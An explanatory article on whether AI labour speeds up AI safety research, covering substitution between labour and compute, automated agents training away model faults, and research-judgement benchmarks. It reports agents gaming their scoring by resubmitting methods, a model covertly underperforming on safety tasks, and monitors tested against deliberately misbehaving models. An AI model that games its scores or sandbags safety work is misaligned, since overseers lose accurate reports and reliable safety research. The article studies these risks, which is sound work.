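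software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If both inputs triple, software progress becomes three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, about 40% of the increase from tripling both. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, while METR puts it at 80%. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives, without access to its accounts. Regular figures on how companies divide their computing power would help settle this, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing them.

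### Can labour replace computing power?

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can replace computing power up to a point. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. His formula has a σ of 1, and the general version is

progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is labour and C is research computing, both relative to their starting levels. The choice of σ makes an enormous difference when labour becomes cheap and computing power stays fixed.

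| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 12.6 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 35 times |

With a σ of 0.5, progress cannot exceed 2.2 times the old rate, however many researchers the funder adds, because they all have to wait for experiments to finish. With a σ of 2, clever researchers can work around limited experiments, for example by learning more from small ones.

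The data do not show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending and staffing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. One version of the calculation gave a value well above 1. A second version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave a value close to zero. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to choose between the two versions.

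A similar problem affects individual researchers, because code is of limited use without the planning and interpretation that go with it. METR (2026) modelled what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implied for the people writing the code. In one scenario that fits the figure, AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast, but researchers get only 2.75 times as much done. Employees' own estimates have another weakness, because a gain in speed can exceed the gain in value. METR (2026) explains in a survey of AI users that people are tempted to use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

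All this evidence is also skewed towards work with clear answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to check.

### AI researchers working on safety

Some safety research has clear answers too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

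For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score combined three to five public tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

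The best method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so.

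The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues ran another comparison without these weaknesses, in which they gave some agents a human idea as a starting point and let others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well, so experienced researchers' initial ideas added nothing measurable, at least on this kind of task.

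Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five of them for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the computing for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so $960 would pay for about six hours of one researcher's time.

Chen and colleagues also asked a Claude model to train an early version of a slightly more capable one. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it trained scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is promising for a commercial model, but the audit covered only these ten faults, and the Claude model had spent the whole time trying to raise the score on it.

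The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but better agents might be harder to catch.

When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Someone therefore has to build several good tests for each fault before cheap AI labour is useful, and nobody can build a test for a fault that has not yet appeared.

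Slow experiments would also reduce the advantage. Some faults may show up only when an AI system works on its own for days. Running 150 experiments takes 75 hours of machine time if each lasts half an hour, but 10,800 hours if each lasts three days. A funder could run them all at once on 150 machines, but then no experiment could build on the results of another.

### Judging which research to do

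AI models are much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

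A simple example shows how much the gap might matter. If each pair contains a project worth 3 and one worth 1, choosing at random gives an average of 2. A judge who is right 60% of the time averages 2.2, 10% more than chance, and one who is right 77% of the time averages 2.54, 27% more. The difference could be much larger if a few projects are worth far more than the rest.

Human reviewers often disagree about strong proposals, so in some of the pairs the model may have been right and the experts wrong. Nobody can train a model to have good research judgement, or show that it has any, without some other way of knowing which research was good.

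The same applies to research whose results are hard to check. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis, Irving and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss mistakes. A funder also can't assume that every mistake is accidental, since OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety tasks.

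### Will safety research keep up?

AI may speed up work on making models more capable before it does much for safety. Capability researchers have plenty of quick tests, and companies have a commercial reason to give them the most computing power. Chen and colleagues partly share this worry. They expect alignment research to keep progressing, but perhaps more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

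This matters because safety research has to produce a way to control a dangerous AI system before that system is built. Suppose that at today's pace, the system and the control method are both six years away. If AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.4 times as fast, the system arrives in three years and the method in a little over four. The world is then worse off than if AI had sped up neither, because the system exists for more than a year before the method does.

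One answer to this argument is that the same models can work on both. The ten faults in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were as well suited to AI agents as most capability problems are. The argument is much stronger for questions that lack tests, and it depends on how companies divide their computing power.

OpenAI's record on that is discouraging. In July 2023, it promised its Superalignment team, which later ran the fast grants programme, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

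Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, its value would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% referred to the computing power the company had in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's supply is less than 1% of its supply three years later. A donor negotiating a similar commitment would do better to ask for a share of each year's total and for the figures to be published.

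Donors can also rent computing power for independent researchers, but they can't always rent the best models. Both the October mathematics and much of the acceleration at Anthropic involved models the companies had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes objections to this. An outside group may therefore have weaker AI researchers than the company it is trying to keep safe.

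### What money can now buy in AI safety

For safety questions with several good tests, a funder can now make progress without waiting for more people, by buying thousands of attempts and keeping the few that work. These questions include training away known faults and probably improving monitors against models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The mathematical results suggest that the same could work for theoretical questions if somebody states them precisely enough for a proof to be checked.

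Other questions still depend on people with good judgement, who have to decide which faults matter, notice new ones, and judge whether a test result or a proof will hold for future AI systems. More computing power would produce more proposed answers, but the experts who can assess them are already short of time.

The work that AI agents do well also costs too little to use up a very large funding pool. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week to reduce all ten faults together in a larger model. At $4 an hour per agent, that comes to about $8,000 in model use. A thousand such runs a year would cost about $8 million, less than half a per cent of what charities expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Training the models in those experiments costs extra, and experiments on the largest models could cost far more.

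The most valuable researcher to hire may now be someone who can turn a vague worry into a set of good tests, because cheap agents can then do much of the rest. Suppose such a person costs $500,000 a year and produces ten sets of tests. Each set costs $50,000 in human time, about fifty times the cost of the agents that use it. The supply of such people therefore still limits how fast the field moves, although each can now do much more. That limit could loosen if models start to match experts on tests like TASTE, but a model that had learned to agree with the experts would also share their mistakes.
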